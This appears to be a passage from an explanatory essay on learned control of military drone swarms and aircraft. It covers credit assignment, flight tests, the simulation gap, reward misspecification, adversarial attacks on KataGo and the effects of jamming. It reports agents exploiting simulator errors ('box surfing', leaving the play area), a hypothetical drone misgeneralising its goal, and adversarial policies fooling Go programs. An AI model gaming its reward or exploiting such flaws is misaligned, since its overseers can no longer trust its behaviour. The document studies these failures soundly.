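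The difference between the result and the critic's estimate is called the advantage, *A*. MAPPO also limits how far one round of training can change a policy, so that a lucky run cannot overturn a policy that has worked in thousands of others. Training maximises the smaller of *rA* and *A* times a clipped *r*, where *r* is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clipped *r* is kept within a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and a successful action had a probability of 50%, raising that probability above 60% does not increase the quantity being maximised.

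Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared MAPPO with QMIX and other methods in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, the smaller team won about 94% of games when trained with MAPPO and 39% when trained with QMIX. In simulated football, teams starting from a corner kick scored in 66% of attempts with MAPPO and 16% with QMIX. The training ran on a desktop machine with one graphics card, whereas some earlier successes in team games had used tens of thousands of processor cores.

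Centralised information helped less than the theory might suggest. Yu and colleagues also tested a version whose critic received only local observations, and it did about as well on most of the 23 StarCraft maps. The global critic helped more in the 27-unit battle and in five-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The football result is weak evidence about hidden information, because each simulated player could observe the whole pitch.

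### Which robot earned the reward?

A team reward tells the robots how well they did together, but not which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose three search robots have two areas to cover, and the team reward is the number of areas covered. Robots 1 and 2 are in the first area and robot 3 is in the second, so the reward is 2. If training credits each robot with 2, robots 1 and 2 get as much credit as robot 3, even though removing either one would not lower the reward. The learning algorithm can still work out each robot's contribution by trying many arrangements, but it needs more trials as the team grows, because every robot's result also depends on what all the others did.

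An older remedy, the difference reward, credits each robot with the team's reward minus what that reward would have been without the robot. Removing either robot 1 or robot 2 alone leaves both areas covered and the reward unchanged. Removing robot 3 leaves the second area empty and lowers the reward by 1. The credits are therefore 0, 0 and 1.

These credits add up to 1 while the team earned 2, so they are not shares of the reward. A robot with a credit of 0 can still be useful, because either robot in the first area can leave without reducing the reward, but if both leave, the reward falls to 1. The calculation assumes that the other robots stay where they are, which may not hold when all of them are learning at once.

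Difference rewards can also miss an obvious improvement. If all three robots are in the first area, the reward is 1, and removing any one of them doesn't change it. Every robot therefore gets a credit of 0, although any of them could raise the reward to 2 by moving to another area.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) is a method that compares a robot's action with the other actions it could have taken, instead of with the robot's absence. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and subtracts the average value of the robot's options from the value of the action it took, weighting each option by how often the robot's policy picks it. The table shows this calculation for robots that choose either area with equal probability.

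| Situation | Team reward | Reward without the robot | Difference reward | Average over the robot's two options | COMA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, sharing the first area with robot 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot 3, alone in the second area | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Any robot, with all three in the first area | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Because the first area is crowded, COMA makes all three robots less likely to choose it. If all of them switched at once, they would crowd into the second area instead, which is one reason to change policies in small steps. Real tasks have no exact table of rewards, so COMA's critic has to estimate the values, and errors in those estimates make the credit inaccurate. Amato reports that newer methods tend to outperform COMA. One of them, MAPPO, does not calculate a separate counterfactual for each robot, which suggests that explicit credit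 assignment is not always worth doing.

### Learned control in real aircraft

The best-known tests of learned control in military aircraft began with dogfights, close-range combat between fighter planes. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated contest called AlphaDogfight. An agent from Heron Systems beat a human pilot 5–0, according to *The Setup*, an anonymous web page on artificial-weapons.pages.dev.

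DARPA then put learned agents into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA, which made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School described them as the first use of machine-learning agents to control a fighter's flight path. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the tests, says the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit but never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

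The flights showed that a learned agent could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, but not that it fought better than a person. Breaking Defense reports that when reporters asked who had won, DARPA's programme manager replied that the question missed much of the tests' purpose. The school's commandant said there was no way yet to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control as safe to fly.

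In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, in its Gripen E fighter. Helsing trained Centaur with reinforcement learning, according to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. The scenarios took place beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* describes how the agent faced a crewed Gripen D on 3 June. Saab (2025) says Centaur flew the manoeuvres itself and cued the pilot to fire.

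Accounts of the Gripen tests differ on how many flights took place in the aircraft. Saab says all three did, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two took place in a simulator and that a pilot carried out the agent's commands on the third. Saab had direct knowledge of the tests but also a commercial interest in them.

The X-62A flew again in April 2026, this time with an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used the sensor's data to complete 27 intercepts over eight flights. In each intercept, the X-62A flew into position against a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the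 intercepts successful, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force says how it trained the agents for these flights, so they are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than the Gripen tests.

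AI flew only one aircraft in each of these trials, so none tested whether learned agents can coordinate. DARPA lists flights with several aircraft as a later stage of its programme.

### Learned teamwork in simulated air combat

In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) tested learned teamwork, though only in simulation. They set two F-16s against two others in the Brazilian Air Force's simulator. They began with a hand-written program for each aircraft and replaced only the part that controls the engagement. The old rules still handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

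The experiment had two versions. In one, a learned policy controlled only the leader of the blue team. In the other, both blue aircraft used the same learned policy. The red aircraft always followed rules written by experts. Each fight began head-on, with the teams 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and the policy chose a new heading and speed about every five seconds.

The blue team earned a higher reward when its aircraft pointed towards the red ones while the red ones pointed away, and a higher one still if the blue aircraft with the better angle was also faster. Dantas and colleagues had first tried individual rewards, such as one for closing the distance to an opponent, but the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. They observed this informally, without a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect from the credit assignment problem. A reward for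 each aircraft's own position makes credit easy to assign, but it gives an aircraft no reason to cover its partner.

The team trained four learning algorithms five times each. PPO, the single-agent algorithm from which MAPPO derives, earned the highest reward in both versions. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of its fights and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had programmed these behaviours.

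The published results include reward curves, fight lengths and the pilots' opinions, but no win rate. A fight ended when either side lost an aircraft or when another part of the program took control, so a short fight was not necessarily a victory. Dantas and colleagues take short fights with high rewards as a sign of decisive engagements. That is plausible, but the reward measured position and speed, not which side lost an aircraft.

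The experiment also avoided much of the difficulty of a real swarm. Both blue aircraft received the same description of the whole scene, so they did not have to coordinate from separate, partial views. They flew at a constant altitude, and their opponents did not learn. The researchers warn that a policy trained this way may fit one predictable adversary too closely.

### From simulation to reality

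Learning by trial and error takes so much flying that it is impractical with real aircraft, so swarms train in a simulator, where collisions also do no damage. Each of the Brazilian training runs lasted 500,000 steps. At about five seconds a step, that is roughly 29 days of continuous flight, which the simulator completed in less than seven hours.

A policy trained in a simulator performs worse in the real world because the simulator is always partly wrong. Researchers call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. It is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A real aircraft may respond a little later than the simulated one, its sensor may lose a target against the sun, and wind or a worn part may change how it turns. Training can widen the gap because it rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour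 that exploits a mistake in the program.

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and crude in another. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses physics-based flight software and calculates each aircraft's motion 100 times a second. But it represents a cannon as a zone in front of the aircraft, and uses the same zone for two different types of aircraft. A policy trained in this simulator might learn realistic turns but an inaccurate estimate of when its aircraft is in danger.

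After the early X-62A flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Some of those changes presumably corrected for the differences from simulation, but the total does not show how many.

Missing sensor data can sharply reduce a policy's performance even in a simulator. In a separate experiment, Dantas and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a pilot from 30 recordings of an attack manoeuvre in a flight simulator. The best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's control inputs when it received speeds and accelerations along with the basic instrument readings, but only 67% with the basic readings alone. For a simpler network without memory, the figure fell from 73% to 32%. The researchers also added artificial recordings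 to the training set, but when the networks already had full information, each added batch made them less accurate.

Engineers can narrow the gap by varying conditions in the simulator during training, such as the wind, the sensor noise and the delay before a command takes effect. A policy that works across these variations is more likely to work in the real world. But engineers can only vary conditions they have thought of, and varying them too much may produce a cautious policy that performs no task especially well.

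A swarm can differ from its simulation in more ways than a single aircraft can. Messages arrive late or not at all, and robots that have worn differently no longer behave identically. Robots that trained together may also rely on one another's exact timing. For example, robot 1 may have learned to leave a room because robot 2 always enters two seconds later. If robot 2's motor slows down, the room can go unsearched. Neither robot has broken down, so testing each one separately would not reveal the fault.

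In a war, conditions also keep changing after training ends. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms, which could make a system less accurate at recognising soldiers as the conflict goes on. An enemy would also change its behaviour on purpose, which is a different problem from bad weather or a faulty motor.

### What a reward leaves out

Even a perfect simulator would not help if the reward described the wrong goal. Researchers call this reward misspecification. A search team that receives a reward of 1 for every area it enters may learn to enter each one and leave without searching it.

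For an armed swarm, an obvious reward would be the number of targets destroyed. But a commander may want to hold a bridge without destroying it, save ammunition for the next day, spare soldiers who are surrendering, or let a retreating column go because a ceasefire is close. They also want to avoid killing civilians and their own troops. If one policy destroys five enemy vehicles and another destroys six along with a bus full of passengers, a reward that counts only enemy vehicles gives the second a higher score.

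The designers could subtract 10 points for each civilian death. The simulator knows where every simulated civilian is, so it can apply the penalty reliably during training. But a fixed penalty weighs each death against the same number of destroyed vehicles in every situation. The policy would gain points from an attack that destroyed eleven vehicles and killed one civilian, whether the vehicles were about to overrun a town or parked and out of fuel. The law requires someone to judge the expected military advantage in the circumstances, and a fixed penalty cannot replace that judgment. The policy also learns from the penalty only about the civilians in the simulator. If they always run from gunfire, it may learn nothing about people who hide in a truck.

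The swarm does not receive this reward in the field. Amato explains that the learning algorithm uses rewards to evaluate policies, but the agents can act without them. Unless training continues during the mission, a swarm that kills a civilian gets no penalty and keeps following the policy it learned beforehand.

A correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour if an unintended goal earns the same reward as the intended one during training. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. If every convoy in training belonged to the enemy, following any convoy would have earned the full reward, and the mistake would not have shown until the drone encountered a convoy that wasn't the enemy's. Developers could easily make this error if they trained a drone on a limited set of simulated scenes.

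When people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down, designers can train a policy to imitate them, as Dantas and colleagues did with the attack manoeuvre. This requires no reward, but the policy depends on the examples. All 30 recordings came from one pilot and began at the same point, so they contained little about how to handle unexpected events.

Designers can also enforce some requirements with separate software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that checks commands before they reach the aircraft's controls. The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the aircraft is within its limits and zero at the edge, and alters any command that would push the value below zero. In September 2024, it passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A with a person flying, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits.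 The same kind of filter could correct a learned policy. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force also tried safety rules during the April 2026 tests that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

These filters suit limits that software can calculate from measurements, such as a minimum altitude or the distance to another aircraft. A rule against attacking civilians would depend on the perception software to recognise them. If that software labelled a bus as a military truck, the filter would allow the attack.

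## How rival learning systems adapt to each other

The red aircraft in the Brazilian air-combat simulation followed the same rules in every fight, so the blue team had one fixed problem to solve. A real enemy would change its behaviour after a few defeats. The blue policy would then face tactics it had not trained against, and once its designers retrained it, the enemy would have to adapt again. Neither side can practise against the other, so each trains against its best model of the other, built from whatever it has observed or captured.

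Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for this kind of arms race. Its clearest results concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the policy that scores highest on average against one particular opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and each win adds one point while each loss subtracts one. The best response is to always play paper, which beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per round. Always playing rock would lose an average of 0.1 points per round, and always playing scissors would lose 0.2.

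Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against a fixed policy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it in a form that amounts to

*E*(σ) = max *u*(τ, σ) − *v*

where σ is the fixed policy, *u*(τ, σ) is the opponent's average gain from playing τ against it, and the maximum is over every τ the opponent could choose. The last term, *v*, is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is zero, so the player in the example has an exploitability of 0.3. A player who mixes the three moves equally loses nothing on average to anybody and has an exploitability of zero. If both players mix equally, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes the pair of policies a Nash equilibrium.

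Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is safe, but on average it gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every round until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors. One compromise, the restricted Nash response, is to train against an imaginary opponent who follows the predicted behaviour with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. Raising *p* increases the gains if the prediction is right and the possible losses if it is wrong.

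### Cyclic superiority

The best response to constant paper is scissors, to scissors is rock, and to rock is paper. A player who follows this cycle beats the previous choice each time but never gets better at the game. Moving from the original mixture to constant paper even raises the player's exploitability from 0.3 to 1.

*Intransitive Machines* (2018) uses the term "cycle of superiority" for any case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles also arise when commanders divide limited forces, as in the game Colonel Blotto. In one version, two commanders each divide six units among three hills. The larger force takes each hill, and whoever takes more hills wins. Sending two units to every hill loses to sending three, three and none. That split loses to four, one and one, which takes the first and third hills. Four, one and one loses to the even split, which takes the second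 and third.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent wins, so an agent that beats a strong opponent also beats the weaker ones. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents are offset by its losses to others.

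Most games combine differences in overall skill with cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares these games to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at that level of skill. The top narrows towards its upper end, so cycles should matter less among very strong players. If that also held for weapons, a side could escape the arms race by making its policy good enough.

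### Self-play, leagues and response oracles

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. This matters because an agent that wins or loses every game learns little about which moves helped. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess and Go. It can also work in games where players cannot see everything. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned a strategy game of this kind through self-play and held the top of the public ranking for two months.

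But self-play assumes that a version that beats the previous one is better overall, which fails when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained by self-play tend to overfit to one opponent and forget how to beat older ones. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training each agent against a mixture of all its opponent's past strategies. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent has used all three moves equally often, no move does better than another against that mixture, so the agent has no reason to switch to counter the latest one. However, many old versions are too weak to learn from, so a later variant picks the difficult ones more often.

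Designers can also keep a league, a standing pool of varied opponents. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a pool of its highest-rated versions, a separate store of past versions, and hand-written players with typical human weaknesses. A new version replaces the lowest-rated member of the rated pool only if its own rating is higher.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build such a pool more systematically. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a loop that simulates games between all the policies found so far, works out how a player restricted to those policies should mix them, and trains a best response to that mixture. The new policy joins the pool and the loop repeats.

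In rock-paper-scissors, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) might start with a pool of policies containing only rock. The best response is paper, which joins the pool. In a game restricted to rock and paper, a sensible player always chooses paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the solution is to play each with equal probability. No policy gains anything against that mixture, so the loop stops. PSRO finds this equilibrium because it keeps the old policies. Responding only to the latest policy would lead back to rock and repeat the cycle.

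In a game with finitely many policies, this procedure eventually reaches an equilibrium, though it may first have to add every policy to the pool. In large games researchers can't calculate an exact best response, so they train one and hope it is close. If the trained opponent finds no way to win, a different opponent might still find one. Bighashdel and colleagues quote a description of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE", meaning a Nash equilibrium. The choice of mixture also matters. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), another survey, warns that responding only to the current equilibrium can overfit to the policies already in the pool.

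The evidence on how well these methods work is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze trained policies and then trained a fresh opponent against each. Policies from leagues and PSRO were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but the fresh opponents eventually won more than half their games against every policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in a small three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained exploiters won less and less as the agent's self-play went on.

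In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program trained against all its predecessors. The programs became robust against opponents in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Some arms races therefore improve both sides instead of cycling through the same strategies, at least when both sides keep training against earlier opponents.

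### Hide-and-seek

A well-known demonstration of learned strategy and counter-strategy is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a walled area with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

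At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. After about 75 million more, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.

The researchers expected the contest to end here. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move even when they weren't on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

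OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, later wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to counter box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. A side can therefore learn the right counter and still be unable to carry it out. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the layout less. Baker and colleagues doubted that this game would produce a seventh stage, so the experiment is evidence of several rounds of adaptation but not of an endless race.

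### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether great strength protects a policy from exploitation. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by self-play. They trained an adversarial agent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The agent could submit any position to the copy and see how it would play, but had no access to the numbers inside its network.

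The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. That result implies that the patched program's true loss rate against that adversary was probably below 0.3%. But when the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version, it won all 1,048 of its games.

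The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary also won 97% of games when KataGo searched ahead through about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any person. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

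The adversary was a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary. Under the spinning-top picture, we would expect few cycles that include a player as strong as KataGo.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played a more recent KataGo in 2026, the organisers gave him two free stones and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

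### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including positions from the ring attack in the program's training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the defended program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developer's own training on attack positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network works outwards from small patches, which its developer had suggested might explain its trouble with large rings.

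| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023 version) | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
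| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary was of little use once the defender searched further ahead, as its win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But another adversary still won 42% of games at a far deeper search, and its training used only about a quarter of the computing power used for the defender.

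After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the latest adversary, usually in over 95% of games, and still beat the earlier ones. It did not learn a general defence against rings. The successful attacks differed in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, which are minor differences to a person. A novice who understands the idea can guard against all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal may never encounter the situations it misjudges.

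Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, even though finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The attacker has the advantage because it needs only one new method that works, while the defender has to resist all of them. They suggest that PSRO might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they did not test it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still described KataGo as exploitable, but based this on earlier attacks.

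### Deceiving learned perception

An enemy can also deceive the software that identifies what a sensor is looking at. The trained software relies on proxy features that people might not use or even notice, so an enemy can look for a change that alters those features but leaves the object as it was. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this sensitivity as a known property of deep neural networks, and Wang and colleagues note that it affects even image classifiers that match people on standard tests.

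An enemy may want to trick the software into missing a real target or attacking a false one. Both kinds of deception can endanger civilians. Suppose a weapon attacks anything that matches the profile of a military truck by at least 80%, and the enemy alters its trucks so that they score 60%. If the weapon's owners lower the threshold to 50%, the weapon will find the trucks again but will also attack a bus that scores 55%.

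Defences tend to lag because the defender has to settle on a recogniser before the attacker chooses how to deceive it. After an attack works, the defender must notice it, collect examples, retrain and retest the software, and install it on every machine. Training on deceptive examples helps, but it takes a lot of computing and can make a recogniser less accurate on ordinary images. The board game Go has no such trade-off, according to Tseng and colleagues, and it gives an attacker only a limited set of legal moves. If defences fail in Go, they will probably be harder to build for a camera in the field. However, deceiving that camera is also harder than altering a stored picture, because the object has to fool the software from changing angles and in changing light.

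In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents wrote attacks on a humanoid robot's sensors and motor commands, while opposing agents wrote checks to catch them. When the defenders added limits on what counted as a plausible reading, later attacks stayed just inside those limits. Without any defence, 30 of 40 attacked runs failed. With a defence, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against the kinds of attack that had stopped it before. The checks fixed particular failures but left some classes of attack unsolved.

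### What carries over to war

The Go adversaries trained against an exact copy of their opponent, but armies usually don't have such a copy. Wang and colleagues tried their adversary, without retraining, on two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. An enemy who can't examine a swarm's software may therefore have trouble finding its weaknesses.

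A drone that comes down intact can expose its software to the enemy. Ukrainian officials reported finding readable code in one in Zaporizhzhia. An enemy who recovers a working policy can run it in a simulator and train against it in private. If all the machines in a swarm carry copies of one policy, they share its weaknesses until the next update. Encryption and frequent updates can make a captured copy less useful.

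Data are scarcer in war than in games. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 132 million games, which took 34 hours on OpenAI's computers, before they learned to lock the ramps away. An army can also simulate millions of battles, but it has to guess how the enemy will behave. If the guess is wrong, extra training improves the policy against the simulated enemy but not against the real one. The army can correct the guess only through real engagements, and it loses equipment and perhaps lives in each one.

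Some engagements produce no data. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that nobody can verify what drones saw or attacked on jammed missions. He is concerned with legal responsibility, but the side that launched the drones also loses the information it needs to see that the enemy has adapted.

People may do much of the adapting. The Go expert learned the ring attack from game records alone, and soldiers who survive several drone attacks may notice a pattern without a computer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes machine-learning systems as adapting in real time, but a swarm that does not keep training during its missions resembles the frozen KataGo, which made the same mistake game after game, and the enemy has until the next update to find such a mistake.

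He also cites the hide-and-seek experiment as evidence that such weapons may exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. The agents' use of shelters and ramps supports this claim, because those strategies made physical sense and nobody had programmed them. Box surfing is weaker evidence because it relied on an error in the simulator, and a drone that had learned a similar trick would probably fail in the air.

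An enemy can also take away options that a policy depends on, for example by jamming a link or blocking a route. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports tests of this on agents trained by self-play, mostly in simplified poker. An adversary that chose which actions to block did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. These games are tiny compared with a battle, but the gap was wider in the larger game, so the results give no reason to expect that complexity would protect a swarm.

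The mathematics applies to war less well than the experiments do. War is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose, and so can civilians who belong to neither. A policy with zero exploitability guarantees its owner at least a certain score in a zero-sum contest, but not when the two sides also share an interest in keeping a ceasefire or avoiding a massacre.

### Strength against known opponents

A learned swarm's record in exercises and combat is weak evidence of how it will perform against its next opponent, though armies will want to judge it by that record. The record is good evidence about opponents the swarm has already faced, but the next one is not a random draw from that group. The enemy will have dropped whatever failed and kept whatever worked, and a swarm that wins often gives the enemy a strong reason to look for a counter.

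Even a ranking of known opponents can mislead. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better and rock was useless. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet.

*VGC-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that play competitive Pokémon, showed that highly rated agents could still be exploited. The researchers trained a new opponent against the highest-rated agent in each of four categories, and all four opponents ended up winning about 100% of their games. One of the project's agents had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players who faced it repeatedly could adapt and beat it.

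*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have only learned those opponents' quirks. A better test is to give an independent team a copy of the policy and a budget to train an opponent that beats it. The policy is at least as exploitable as the team's win rate shows, but if the team fails, the policy may be robust or the team may have searched badly. In the nine rounds of Go training, three of the defended versions looked unusually strong because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the ninth adversary later beat all three.

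## Why competition removes people from the engagement

A swarm's opponents can adapt to the people who control it as well as to its software. A pilot needs a working link, time to decide and few enough drones to monitor, and an enemy can cut the link, attack faster or send more drones. Armies can respond by automating another step of the engagement. Ukraine and Russia have often done this, though they have also found ways to keep a person involved, with drawbacks.

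### Jamming cuts the link

In 2022 Ukrainian crews mostly flew commercial quadcopters by radio, and Russian forces jammed the signal. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Russia then had roughly one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front. When crews moved to other frequencies, Russian forces jammed those too. In February 2025 the same researchers estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the reasons.

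Jamming near the target helps explain why lock-on homing spread so quickly. But homing is no use if the link fails before the pilot has found a target, so jamming over a wider area gives an army a reason to automate the search as well. Bondar attributes Russia's move beyond remote control to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy drone losses. Her main example is the V2U, which had no modem by October 2025.

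Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control until the strike. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and radio jammers cannot affect the video and commands the cable carries. Russian forces used these drones widely in the Kursk region from August 2024, and Ukraine soon built its own. Early models reached about 10 kilometres and later ones 20 or more. The spool adds weight that could have gone to explosive or a larger battery, and the cable can snag or break. Fibre is also a poor fit for large swarms, because many drones trailing cables over one field get in each other's way.

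A relay, usually another drone flying higher up, can repeat the radio signal from a better position. This requires an extra aircraft, and if the enemy finds the relay by its transmissions and shoots it down, every drone using it loses contact at once.

People can also set limits before launch, such as an area, a time window and a list of permitted targets. These limits work without a link to the drone, but without one, nobody can call off the attack if a bus drives into the area. A stricter limit would make the drone abandon its mission whenever it lost contact, but then the enemy could defeat every attack by jamming alone.

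### Fast attacks shorten the time to decide

Time pressure is clearest in air defence. In September 2022 Russia began launching Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that carry a warhead to stored coordinates. They fly at about 185 kilometres an hour, slowly enough for crews with machine guns on pickup trucks to shoot some down. In 2025 Russia flew many of them above the range of those guns, and Ukraine turned to interceptor drones. Russia also introduced a jet-powered version, which Ukrainian military intelligence said could reach 370 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a crew that detects the jet three kilometres away has 29 seconds before it arrives, compared with 58 seconds for the propeller version.

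Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, led the team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that people and machines together would usually make better decisions than machines alone, but that machines alone are faster. He quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

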